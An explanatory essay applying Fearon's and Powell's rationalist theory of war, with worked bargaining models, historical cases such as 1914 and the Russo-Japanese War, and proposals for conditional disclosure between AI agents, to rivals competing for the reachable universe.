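# Why rational agents with rival values might still fight over the cosmic future

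## Why conflict between rational rivals is a puzzle

The rationalist theory of war is a body of work in political science on why states fight when fighting destroys things that both sides could have kept. Researchers assume that each side is a rational agent that pursues its own goals and bears its own losses, and they ask what stops two such agents from settling. James Fearon set out the best-known version in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell revised it in 2006. The reasoning also applies to agents other than states, such as political movements or artificial agents with different goals, and to a prize as large as the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach.

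Brian Tomasik (2013) gave a simple example of such a contest in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. Two movements are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, a machine with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's, and the winner can impose its values on everything within reach. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if it means losing most wild habitat. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0 and has a 50% chance of winning, so each side's expected value from the race is 50.

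Tomasik then sketches a deal. The welfarists would remove about 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care least about, such as insects that the bigger animals can do without. They would keep some copies of everything for diversity, and add robot animals and simulations that do not suffer. If each side rates this at about 60% of complete victory, each gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50. The numbers are invented, but deals like this are often possible when two sides care about different things, because each can give up what it values least.

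### What the rivals would be fighting over

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated how much anyone setting out from Earth could ever affect. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, light that leaves Earth today will never get beyond galaxies now about 16.5 billion light years away. The region within that distance contains roughly 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. The usable amount may be far smaller. Spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter, and about 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, which may be impossible to use. Ord's figures assume the standard cosmological model, which has strong support but is not settled. The limits would be different if the expansion were not accelerating.

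People with almost any ambitious goal have a reason to want a share of the universe's stars and raw materials. Tomasik lists groups that otherwise have little in common: egoists who would like to run happy simulations of themselves, people who want to create minds that explore ever harder challenges, and negative utilitarians (who give priority to reducing suffering) who could use the computing power to work out how to reduce it.

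*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, gives reasons to doubt that the rivalry will end with everyone wanting the same future. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. This disagreement hardly matters today, because both want less disease and poverty. But with advanced technology, each could pursue a very specific ideal and might regard the other's as mostly a waste of resources.

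Agents who disagree can still divide resources between them. In an example from Forethought, people with fairly ordinary moral views turn the Milky Way into the utopia they want, while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, take all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups get a future close to the best they could imagine. This works because the first group would gain little from a second galaxy. The gains from dividing resources shrink when both sides have goals that are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much.

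Tomasik gives an extreme case in a footnote. One agent wants only paperclips and has a two-thirds chance of winning everything, while the other wants only staples and has a one-third chance. If neither minds risk, they are indifferent between fighting and splitting the resources two to one. But this comparison leaves out the losses from fighting, which are central to Fearon's model. Once those are included, even these agents do better by dividing the resources.

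### Fearon's bargaining model

The stake between the rivals, A and B, can be represented as a line from 0 to 1. A point x on the line is a division in which A holds the share x and B holds 1 − x. In the simplest case, a share is worth its size, so the division is worth x to A and 1 − x to B.

If they fight over a stake worth 1 to each side, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything otherwise. Fighting has a cost of cA for A and cB for B, both greater than zero. A's expected payoff from a fight is therefore p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB. Because the costs are fractions of the stake's value, they reflect how much each side cares about the stake as well as the damage it would suffer. A side with little to gain from winning has a high cost in this sense even if the fight would barely hurt it.

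A prefers a peaceful division to fighting when x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently when x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − cA and p + cB, the bargaining range, to a fight. This range always exists because both costs are positive. Its width is cA + cB, unless one end falls outside the line from 0 to 1, in which case the range stops at the end of the line. A peaceful division distributes the whole stake, while a fight distributes the stake minus both sides' costs, so peace leaves what the fight would have consumed available to make both sides better off.

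Fearon illustrates this with two people who have $100 to divide and can keep any split they agree on. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the full $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither will accept less than $30, but any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31 leaves both strictly better off than war. In the notation above, p is 0.5, each cost is 0.2 and the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The width of that range, $40, equals the total cost of the war.

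Both sides can prefer a bargain to a fight even when one is stronger. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning, and fighting would reduce A's payoff by 5% of the stake and B's by 10%, whoever wins. Then A will accept no less than 75% of the stake, and B will concede up to 90%. B would therefore keep between 10% and 25%, while its expected payoff from fighting is 10%. Such a division need not be fair. Tomasik accepts that bargains of this kind follow power, and sees no way around it.

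The result shows that acceptable divisions exist, but not which one the rivals will choose. Tomasik borrows a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which selects the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. In the $100 case this is an even split. In a version of the ecologists' race where they have an 80% chance of winning, and with a trade-off curve that Tomasik assumes for illustration, the ecologists get about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared with 80 and 20 from fighting. Real rivals don't have to accept Nash's rule. Each would prefer to settle at the end of the range that favours it, and much of what can go wrong starts with this disagreement.

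When the prize is cosmic, the width of the bargaining range depends on what the fight would destroy. Ord estimates that waiting a million years before setting out would lose only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies. If such a delay were the only loss from a war, the bargaining range would be just 0.0002 wide. That is still more than three million galaxies, but it is such a small share of the whole that a tiny disagreement about p could keep the two sides from finding it. A war with a one in ten chance of destroying both sides, and with them any use of the prize, would open a range 0.1 wide, 500 times as large. An enormous prize therefore does not by itself make agreement easy. For agents with linear goals, it can make ordinary damage seem negligible, so the room for a deal comes mainly from the risk of losing everything.

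### Waste afterwards and temptation beforehand

Fearon distinguishes between judging a fight after it is over (*ex post*) and judging it in advance (*ex ante*). Judged afterwards, a fight is always wasteful if it cost both sides something. If A wins the war over the $100, A ends up with $80 after costs and B loses $20. Both, including the winner, would have been $20 better off if B had handed over the money at the start.

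Before it begins, the same war can look like a reasonable bet, and B would be foolish to hand over everything while it has an even chance of winning. For this reason, Fearon writes, most historians and political scientists separate "wanted" wars, which leaders entered as a gamble worth the likely losses, from "unwanted" ones, and regard only the unwanted kind as hard to explain. He thinks wanted wars also need explaining, because a gamble can be better than doing nothing and still be worse for both sides than a settlement that was open to them. Since both sides know beforehand that fighting will bring losses, the puzzle is why they did not avoid those losses by agreeing on a division that reflected their chances of winning.

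### What the model assumes

The argument requires that there be one true probability that A would win, and that both sides know there is one, though they do not have to know the number. If both are too optimistic, they may not see the range of deals that are better than war. Two people who are each certain of winning the $100 will each value the war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Such a deal still exists, because they cannot both be right.

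Fearon also assumes that neither side prefers to gamble, so each likes a guaranteed half of the stake at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Both sides will accept a wider range of divisions if they dislike risk. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, so that a quarter of the stake is half as good as the whole. Each side would then accept a guaranteed quarter in place of a 50% chance at everything, and any division that gives A between a quarter and three quarters suits both, even if fighting does no harm to either side. Some goals justify much more caution than this on a cosmic scale. Tomasik's egoist who wants a single immortal copy of herself needs only a tiny share of the universe, and would gain far more from being nearly sure of it than from a small chance of getting everything. The section on all-or-nothing values discusses agents that prefer gambles, which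 violate Fearon's assumption.

The stake must also be divisible finely enough for some available split to fall inside the range. Twenty billion galaxies seem easy to divide. When a prize is harder to divide, Fearon argues, the parties can in principle pay each other, link the dispute to other issues or take turns.

The $100 example also assumes that the two people can keep the shares they agree on, a condition that is not in Fearon's list of assumptions. The basic model has a single round, in which any division is final. If either side could later demand more, the existence of a good bargain today would be much less reassuring. Several explanations in later sections begin by dropping this condition.

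### Why anarchy and expected gains are not enough

A familiar explanation, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita formalized, is that war can be rational if both sides expect more from it than from staying at peace. Fearon's objection is that many peaceful settlements are possible, so a side that expects to gain from war has a good reason to renegotiate. Suppose A currently holds $10 of the $100 and B holds $90. War is worth $30 to each, so A expects to gain $20 by starting one. But B would do better to hand over another $30 than to fight, which would leave A with $40 and B with $60.

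When the two sides already hold the whole stake between them, at most one can prefer war to the existing division, because their war payoffs add up to less than the stake. If neither side holds anything yet, as with distant galaxies, both can expect to gain from a war worth $30 to each. But both would still do better with any split that gives each side between $30 and $70. A fight should therefore be compared with the best deal the two could make, rather than with the present situation.

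Another long-standing explanation is anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of any authority able to enforce agreements. Kenneth Waltz, whose 1959 book *Man, the State, and War* made the argument influential, wrote that war occurs "because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon accepts that anarchy matters, but the lack of such an authority explains only why agents are free to fight, not why they would choose a fight that harms both of them over a settlement that does not. The security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself can make another feel less safe, leaves the same gap. Suppose a state arms itself and its frightened neighbour attacks. If the first state foresaw the attack, it needed a reason to prefer that outcome to a bargain. If it did not, it miscalculated, and we still need to explain why the two could not have cleared up the mistake by talking.

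Anarchy comes up again later in a more specific role. If an agent would profit from breaking a deal and nobody can stop it, the other side may refuse to make the deal. This happens only in particular circumstances, which an explanation of conflict needs to specify.

### What counts as rational

A rationalist explanation of conflict assumes that each agent acts rationally on its own goals and suffers the losses that fighting causes. Those goals can be anything, so an agent that wants only paperclips can be rational. The standard for beliefs is strict. Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same conclusion about an uncertain event. If analysts on two sides study the same evidence about weapons and tactics but disagree because the problem is too complicated for them, Fearon counts that as bounded rationality,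 which is outside the theory.

The theory also excludes outright irrationality, whether it comes from nationalist fervour or from leaders who neglect the losses a war will bring. It excludes wars that leaders start because soldiers and citizens will bear those losses. Fearon considers this last mechanism very important in practice, but it involves conflict within each side, and his model treats each side as a single agent. Agents that enjoy fighting for its own sake are excluded as well, since for them a fight need not be wasteful.

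Fearon starts with the ideal case because nobody can tell how much irrationality contributes to war without first knowing what rational agents would do. He even suggests that clearer theory might lead us to give irrationality more importance. Rational leaders would lower their estimate of their own chances of winning when an opponent refused to back down, but Fearon knew of no clear instance of such reasoning in any international crisis. This is a reason to be cautious about using the theory to explain human wars. The concern is weaker for future agents that reason better than people do, but they would still face the obstacles that remain when everyone is rational.

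Those obstacles matter for more than war. Costly conflict here means any struggle, violent or not, that leaves every party worse off than some available agreement would have. Tomasik quotes a 2008 proposal by Ord that charities on opposite sides of the gun control and abortion debates could give the part of their spending that cancels out to a cause both support, leaving the balance between them unchanged. Tomasik wrote that he had not heard of any organisation set up to do this.

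Six mechanisms could keep rational rivals from reaching or keeping a division inside the bargaining range. Private information, meaning what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other cannot observe, can hide the range because each side has a reason to bluff. Shifting power creates a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to fighting fails because at least one would later gain by breaking it, and a declining side may attack before its position gets worse. Stakes that are themselves sources of power make concessions dangerous, because whatever one side gives up makes the other stronger later. First-strike advantages can make every peaceful division unstable if attacking gives much better odds than waiting to be attacked. Races to settle space can use up resources even without fighting, if whoever arrives first keeps a lasting advantage. Indivisible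 stakes may leave no available division inside the range, and agents that value only total victory can produce the same result even when the stake is divisible.

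## Private information and the incentive to bluff

Two rivals can miss a division that suits both because one misjudges the other, and many accounts of particular wars stop there. Fearon objects that rivals can correct such mistakes. If both sides lose by fighting, both gain from clearing up the mistake beforehand, and talking takes almost no effort. An explanation of war therefore also has to show what stopped the rivals from sharing the information they lacked.

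### Disagreement about strength

The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, worked out how large the disagreement must be to rule out peace. Suppose A's chance of winning is pH if A is strong and pL if A is weak. A thinks it is strong with probability qA, and B thinks A is strong with probability qB. No division can satisfy both sides if

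(qA − qB) × (pH − pL) > cA + cB.

The gap between the two beliefs, multiplied by how much A's strength matters to the outcome, has to exceed the total cost of fighting.

Suppose A has built a weapon that nobody has used in battle. If it works, A's chance of winning rises from 30% to 80%. A is 90% sure that it works, B is only 30% sure, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the stake by fighting. Their estimates of A's chance of winning then differ by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is more than their combined losses of 0.2. A will accept no less than 0.65 of the stake, and B will concede no more than 0.55, so they can't agree on a split. If the weapon could raise A's chance by only 15 percentage points, the same disagreement about whether it works would make their estimates differ by only 0.09, which would leave room for a deal.

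Under Harsanyi's principle, rational agents with the same information should reach the same conclusion, so such different beliefs have to come from private information, such as test results that only A has seen. An untested weapon does not by itself prevent a bargain, because two sides with the same scanty evidence share the same estimate, even if it is rough, and can bargain on that basis.

Private information alone does not explain why two rational rivals would both expect to win, because B can treat A's confidence as a sign that A has seen something. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann showed that rational agents cannot "agree to disagree". If their rationality and their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on, the estimates must be equal. Two rational rivals therefore cannot both go on openly expecting to win. They could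 also pool what they know, which would give them a single estimate and a range of deals both would accept. Blainey himself attributed wartime optimism to moods with no basis in fact, so his explanation relies on irrationality. A rationalist account must explain why the two sides keep their evidence to themselves.

### Disagreement about resolve

Rivals who agree about their strength can still fight, because one may not know how much the other is willing to lose. In Fearon's model, A demands a share x of the stake, and B either accepts or fights. B knows its own cost of fighting, but A knows only how likely each possible cost is.

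Suppose A has an even chance of winning a war (p = 0.5) and a war cost of 0.1. B's war cost could be anything from 0 to 0.4, with every value equally likely. If A demands a share x, B fights if its cost is less than x − 0.5, so the chance of war is (x − 0.5)/0.4. A gets x if B accepts and an expected 0.4 if B fights. A larger demand therefore gets A more if B accepts, but makes war more likely.

| A's demand | Chance of war | A's expected payoff |
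|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.400 |

If y = x − 0.5, A's expected payoff is 0.5 + 0.75y − 2.5y², which is highest at y = 0.15. A's best demand is therefore 0.65, which carries a 37.5% chance of war. Demanding 0.5 would guarantee peace, but A does better on average by demanding more and risking war.

Each of the resulting wars is wasteful. If B's cost is 0.1, B would have conceded up to 0.6, much more than the 0.4 A expects from a war. But A cannot tell whether B's limit is 0.6 or 0.9.

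A's best demand would be the safe one if its own cost of war were 0.4 or more, or if its uncertainty about B's cost were small compared with the cost of war. For example, if A knew that B's cost lay between 0.3 and 0.4, it would demand 0.8, which every such B would accept.

In this game, a bigger prize doesn't change the chance of war, even though it makes the costs smaller relative to the stake. If C is the highest cost B could have, the chance of war is ½ − cA/(2C), which depends only on the ratio between the two costs. Dividing all the costs by 100 gives A a cost of 0.001 and B a cost between 0 and 0.004. A's best demand falls to 0.5015, but the chance of war is still 37.5%, because what A could gain by pushing B harder shrinks in proportion to what it could lose from fighting.

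This holds when B's cost of fighting is secret, but not when its strength is. Suppose each side has a cost of 0.05 that both know, while only B knows p, which could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. If A makes its best demand, the chance of war is 1 − (cA + cB)/0.2, or 50%. If both costs fall to 0.005, it rises to 95%. A would then get at most 0.405 by guaranteeing peace, but 0.495 on average by fighting every possible B. For rivals who care about the whole reachable universe and regard ordinary war damage as negligible, secrets about strength are therefore more dangerous than secrets about cost.

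The chance of peace also depends on the rules of the bargaining. *Peace Through Side Payments* (Lu, Lu and Riis, 2021) compares offering an opponent payment for peace with requesting payment from them, when the size of the proposal can reveal what the proposer knows. Many different offers could lead to peace, but none could guarantee it. A request could guarantee peace, but only if it was for one specific amount.

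### Why asking does not help

In the game above, A never asks B how much it is willing to lose. Fearon therefore added a stage in which B can announce anything it likes before A makes its demand. Economists call this cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making the announcement and isn't bound by it.

Suppose B could bring A's demand down from 0.65 to 0.55 by announcing that it was ready to fight. Every B would then announce this, including one with a cost of 0.4 that would have conceded 0.9. A would learn nothing from the announcement and would still demand 0.65. Fearon proved that A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and that the chance of war does not change. His proof covers cases in which A does not choose its demand at random. He thought the result would hold in the remaining cases too, but could not prove it.

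He finds this pattern in the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight, since Russia had reason to issue them whether or not it meant to fight. The German state secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already written on 18 July that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor, meanwhile, concealed how strongly he backed Austria and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. The British foreign secretary may therefore not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

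Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, modelled a crisis over two issues instead of one and found that cheap talk, meaning costless statements, could greatly change the other side's beliefs and actions. A threat over one issue is most convincing when the side that receives it seems highly resolved on that issue and does not seem irresolute on the other. In the model in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010), the threatened state can give in or stand firm, but it can also arm, find new allies or strike first. Costless statements can then affect what it believes about its adversary's intentions. Both results matter for rivals such as Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists, who disagree about many separate things. Fearon's result is strongest when the whole dispute is about the size of a single share.

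B can also back its words with an action that a less determined B would avoid, such as mobilising troops. Often a bluffer would avoid the action because it might start a war, so a determined B may have to run a real risk of war to prove its determination. Such signals do not generally remove the danger of war, and Fearon notes that they can increase it.

### When revealing strength destroys it

A strong side may have convincing evidence of its strength but be harmed too much by revealing it. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a 50% chance if it attacked at once. These estimates added up to well over 100%, and Russia, sure of its strength, made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria in the 1903 negotiations.

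The difference came largely from things that only Japan knew. Its far better intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region and helped it plan an effective offensive. It also knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its army, which few outsiders had seen fight. Most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had done so too. But Russia had no reason to take Japan's word for the quality of its troops. And if Japan had tried to prove its chances of winning by explaining its plan, Russia could have prepared for the attack and reduced those chances.

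The case fits the theory imperfectly. Many Russians looked down on the Japanese military, so prejudice may explain part of what Fearon attributes to missing information. Britain, which had recently allied with Japan, judged Japanese strength more accurately than other European powers did. Outsiders could evidently learn how strong Japan was, but Japan could not safely reveal this to Russia, its likely enemy.

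Fearon admitted that nobody had yet worked out the theory behind this. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) supplied a model in which one side, which may be strong or weak, makes a demand. A rival that rejects the demand can pay to mobilise more forces before the fighting starts, but this is worth the expense only against a strong opponent. Suppose a strong side wins 80% of the time against an unprepared rival and 50% against a prepared one, a weak side wins 40% and 35%, and mobilising costs the rival 0.1 of the stake. The rival will then mobilise if it sees more than a 20% chance that its opponent is strong. If war comes, a strong side does better by 0.3 of the stake when its rival has taken it for weak and not mobilised. Slantchev shows that a strong side will therefore sometimes make the same modest demand as a weak one, giving up the chance of a better deal so that its rival will be unprepared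 if war comes.

Slantchev's historical example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. American leaders looked for signs that China would fight, found few, and sent their troops into North Korea. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers there, but in late November the American command still believed it faced at most about 70,000. If China had shown its army, it might have deterred the advance, but American aircraft might instead have destroyed the exposed troops. Some historians think China wanted the war anyway, in which case it faced less of a dilemma. In Slantchev's account, the Americans mistakenly treated the lack of visible preparation as proof of weakness.

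### What rivals over the cosmic future could hide

Rivals for the resources of the universe would have secrets of all these kinds. Nobody has fought a war with the weapons they might use, and each side would know the results of only its own tests and simulations. By Slantchev's condition, even a modest difference of opinion about such a weapon can rule out a deal if the weapon would decide the outcome. Industrial capacity poses the dilemma China faced in 1950. A side could prove its strength by revealing hidden factories or launch sites, but that would show its rival where to strike.

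Willingness to lose resources for a value is even harder to observe. A group that mainly wants to prevent suffering may regard a lifeless universe as tolerable. A war that could destroy everything then has a lower cost, in Fearon's sense, for this group than for one that wants as many happy lives as possible. But any group could claim not to fear destruction, and would get better terms if its rival believed the claim.

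Agents have another motive to fight when a contest has more than two sides, because an agent that gives way easily to one rival shows the others that they can press it too. Fearon suggests that small nations such as the Finns and the Chechens have fought hopeless wars against large ones partly to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue.

### Evidence the other side can check

B's announcements fail because a bluffer can make them just as easily. Evidence that a bluffer could not produce is more useful, and in some settings the possibility of showing it is enough for all private information to be revealed. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached this result separately in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that whatever a salesman withholds about a product is unfavourable. The seller of the best product therefore shows proof of its quality. Buyers then know that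 a silent seller does not have the best, so the seller of the second best has a reason to show proof as well. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down the scale until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain by showing proof.

It does not carry over directly to Fearon's game, where B gains nothing by proving its cost of fighting. If B proves its cost, A demands as much as B will bear, which leaves B with no more than it would expect from a war. A tough B, with a cost below 0.15, can therefore expect the same whether it shows its evidence or rejects the demand of 0.65 and fights. A weaker B gets 0.35 by staying silent and accepting that demand, and would get less if A knew its cost.

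Two outcomes are therefore possible. If the tough ones show their evidence anyway, A still demands 0.65 from those that stay silent, all of whom accept, and there is no war. If the tough ones don't, the chance of war remains 37.5%. Disclosure would save about 0.066 of the stake on average, all of which would go to A. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies such situations in general, where the other party will hold you to your minimum once it knows what that is. It finds that these games can have several outcomes, and that in some of them the informed side is worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

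The obstacle disappears if B gets a share of what peace saves. Suppose A and B divide the gains equally once both know B's cost. If fighting would cost B nothing, B would then receive 0.55 instead of 0.5, so it would gain by revealing this, and the unravelling could begin. Agents who want their rivals to be honest may therefore have to promise not to use what they learn to take all the gains from peace.

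Unravelling also requires evidence that is easy to produce and that the other side can verify. It can fail if A is unsure whether B has any evidence, since B may be silent because it has none. It also fails when showing the evidence would reveal too much, as it would have for Japan.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) begins with an example in which a country cannot prove its strength without also revealing a vulnerability. One country does not know whether its neighbour's army is strong or weak. The neighbour is also vulnerable to a surprise attack in one of two places. The first country would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it will not attack if it has to guess. The neighbour could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would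 also discover which place is vulnerable. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, and a strong neighbour fights rather than let the inspectors in.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side reveal its private information only to a rival that has bound itself to use it for an agreed bargain. Each side adopts a rule under which it discloses its information if the other side's rule does the same and keeps to the bargain. Otherwise, it withholds the information and punishes the other side. They proved that agents with this ability can sustain any achievable outcome that leaves each side at least as well off, given what it knows, as it would be under the punishment. This includes every outcome that wastes nothing. A side cannot profit by misreporting its strength, because the disclosure is verifiable.

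Two agents following such rules could wait for each other forever. Computer programs can avoid this if each simulates the other but, with a small probability, cooperates without checking. This leaves a little room for cheating. If the programs skip the check 1% of the time, a cheat's expected gain is at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game, according to DiGiovanni and Clifton's formula.

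They also describe how artificial agents might do this. Each agent places a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies work out what each agent's rule requires and report only that. If a copy tries to pass on information that the other agent's rule withholds, the box deletes its contents. In the example of the two countries, the copies could establish that the army was strong and settle the border without letting the first country exploit the weak point. The agents need no outside mediator, but both have to trust the box.

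DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time were transparent enough for the scheme or able to make such conditional commitments. An agent would have to show that the code it hands over is the code that controls it, without exposing the secrets inside. Agents whose developers had not coordinated might be unable to understand each other's commitments. The two sides would still have to agree on one of the many bargains that waste nothing. A copy can reveal only what the agent knows and values, so an honest copy could give a misleading answer if the agent had left part of its arsenal to a separate system and kept no record of it.

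### Why long wars are hard to explain this way

Even if the rivals disclose nothing, fighting should reveal much of what they have hidden. In Slantchev's account, a strong army tends to win battles, both sides see the results, and their expectations converge until they can agree on terms. This helps explain why many wars end long before either side is destroyed. It also implies that a war caused by private information should stop once the two sides have learned enough about each other.

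Many wars go on much longer than that. Powell cites figures in *War as a Commitment Problem* that show 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and 39 at least ten. He also quotes Fearon's own later judgement, from 2004, that after a few years both sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. Wars between states give Powell's objection less support. The 78 fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only six lasted at least five years. Distance might also slow the learning in a cosmic conflict, since news of a battle 10,000 light years away takes at least 10,000 years to arrive.

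Powell's other criticism applies to wars of any length. In the standard models, a side with full information would always rather concede just enough to satisfy its opponent than fight, however large the concession. If B concedes A's minimum of p − cA, B keeps 1 − p + cA. If B fights, it expects 1 − p − cB, which is less by both sides' costs of war, cA + cB. On this view, Britain fought Germany in 1939 because it did not know how much Hitler wanted and so offered too little.

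Powell finds this a strange reading of the 1930s. Britain was very unsure of Hitler's aims at first and made growing concessions to try to satisfy him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more certain of what he wanted and less willing to give it. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he saw no "way of accommodating him". Powell concedes that some uncertainty remained on both sides. But Britain's growing knowledge of its opponent made war more likely, though in the standard models it should have made a settlement easier.

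## Shifting power and preventive attack

Powell's reading of the 1930s requires an explanation of war that does not depend on secrets. Two rivals can agree about their present strength, understand each other's aims and still fight because one of them is about to become stronger. The rising side can offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it could get better ones, and nothing forces it to keep the old deal. The declining side may therefore prefer a preventive attack to bargaining later from a weaker position.

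In the traditional account of preventive war, a declining state attacks now because it expects its rival to attack later. Fearon objected that this account usually leaves out bargaining. The rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has reason to offer its rival concessions. And if a later war would also be wasteful, it is unclear why the declining state should expect one.

### Fearon's model of a rising rival

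In this version of the model, A makes a new demand in each of infinitely many periods, and whoever wins a war keeps the whole stake from then on. Both sides discount each successive period by a factor of δ, so a stake worth 1 in each period is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), in total. War imposes one-time losses of cA on A and cB on B, measured relative to one period's stake. A's chance of winning is p1 in the first period and a higher p2 in every later period. Both sides know all of this.

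From the second period on, a war would be worth (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB to B. A therefore demands p2 + cB(1 − δ) in each of those periods, which leaves B with exactly what it would expect from fighting. In the first period, the most A can do to keep B peaceful is to demand nothing, which gives B the whole stake for that period. The best peace available to B is therefore worth

1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB].

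An immediate war is worth (1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB. B attacks if this is more than the best peace, which simplifies to

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

Suppose A's chance of winning is about to rise from 40% to 70%, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and war reduces B's payoff by 2. If the stake is worth 1 per period, it is worth 10 over the whole future, so B would lose a fifth of that value by fighting. If B fights at once, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. If it waits, A will leave it only 0.1 of the stake in every later period. Even if B gets the whole stake in the first period, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.9 to it, so B attacks.

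If A also loses 2 from fighting, its expected payoff from the war is 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2. An even split in every period would give each side 5, which is better than war for both. A would agree to this split to avoid the war, but from the second period on it could demand 0.9 instead of 0.5, and B would do no better by fighting than by giving in.

B attacks to avoid the terms it would have to accept in a later peace, not because it expects A to attack. In the second period, A can expect 9 from peace and only 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 from war, so it has no reason to start one. Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on imports.

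This can happen even if A is neither greedy nor deceitful and neither side doubts the other's motives. B has a commitment problem too. If B could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting worse terms, A would gain nothing by demanding more, and B would have no reason to attack in the first period. But B cannot credibly commit to this, because in the second period it would rather accept the worse terms than fight.

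### Germany and Russia in 1914

German leaders before the First World War believed Russia's military power was growing dangerously, and Fearon counts this among their reasons for risking a wider war in 1914. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or its ally Austria-Hungary, since war would still have been destructive. But it could have pursued its interests more aggressively in the Balkans and the Near East, where they conflicted with Austria's. German and Austrian leaders greatly feared that a Russian policy favouring the Slavs would destabilise the Austro-Hungarian Empire.

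To avoid a preventive attack by Austria, Russia might have wished to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered the Austrian empire. Fearon thinks this promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a somewhat more aggressive policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one even if it did not want to conquer anybody.

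Fearon does not think this caused the war by itself. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, which would be surprising if they had simply wanted to fight while they still could. Fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to take a risk that came partly from bluffing and misjudgement on all sides.

Historians and political scientists disagree about how often fear of decline is the decisive cause of war. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Jack Levy argued that this fear is rarely enough to cause a war by itself.

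Experiments can separate causes that occur together in historical cases. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), the political scientist Kai Quek used laboratory bargaining games to isolate the effects of private information and of the commitment problem. Conflict was much more common when players faced a commitment problem. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference. These results support the commitment-problem explanation, though a laboratory game cannot show how large the effect would be among governments that face destruction.

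### Why patience makes the problem worse

Patience makes cooperation harder in Fearon's model, although it often helps elsewhere because patient agents care more about keeping a good relationship going. As δ approaches 1, the condition for attack approaches p2 > p1, so any one-period shift in power, however small, is enough to cause a war.

The figures below are calculated from his model, assuming that A starts with a 40% chance of winning and that the harm war does to B is fixed at a fifth of the value of the whole future.

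| Discount factor | First period's share of the whole future | Rise in A's chance above which B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | no rise is large enough |
| 0.7 | 30% | 26 percentage points |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6.7 percentage points |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.6 percentage points |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.06 percentage points |

A can give B a generous share only before the shift. Giving B the whole first period is a large concession if that period holds half of the total value, but if it holds only a thousandth, the concession cannot make up for a slightly smaller share of the rest. Agents who value the next billion years as much as this one would be at the patient end of the table.

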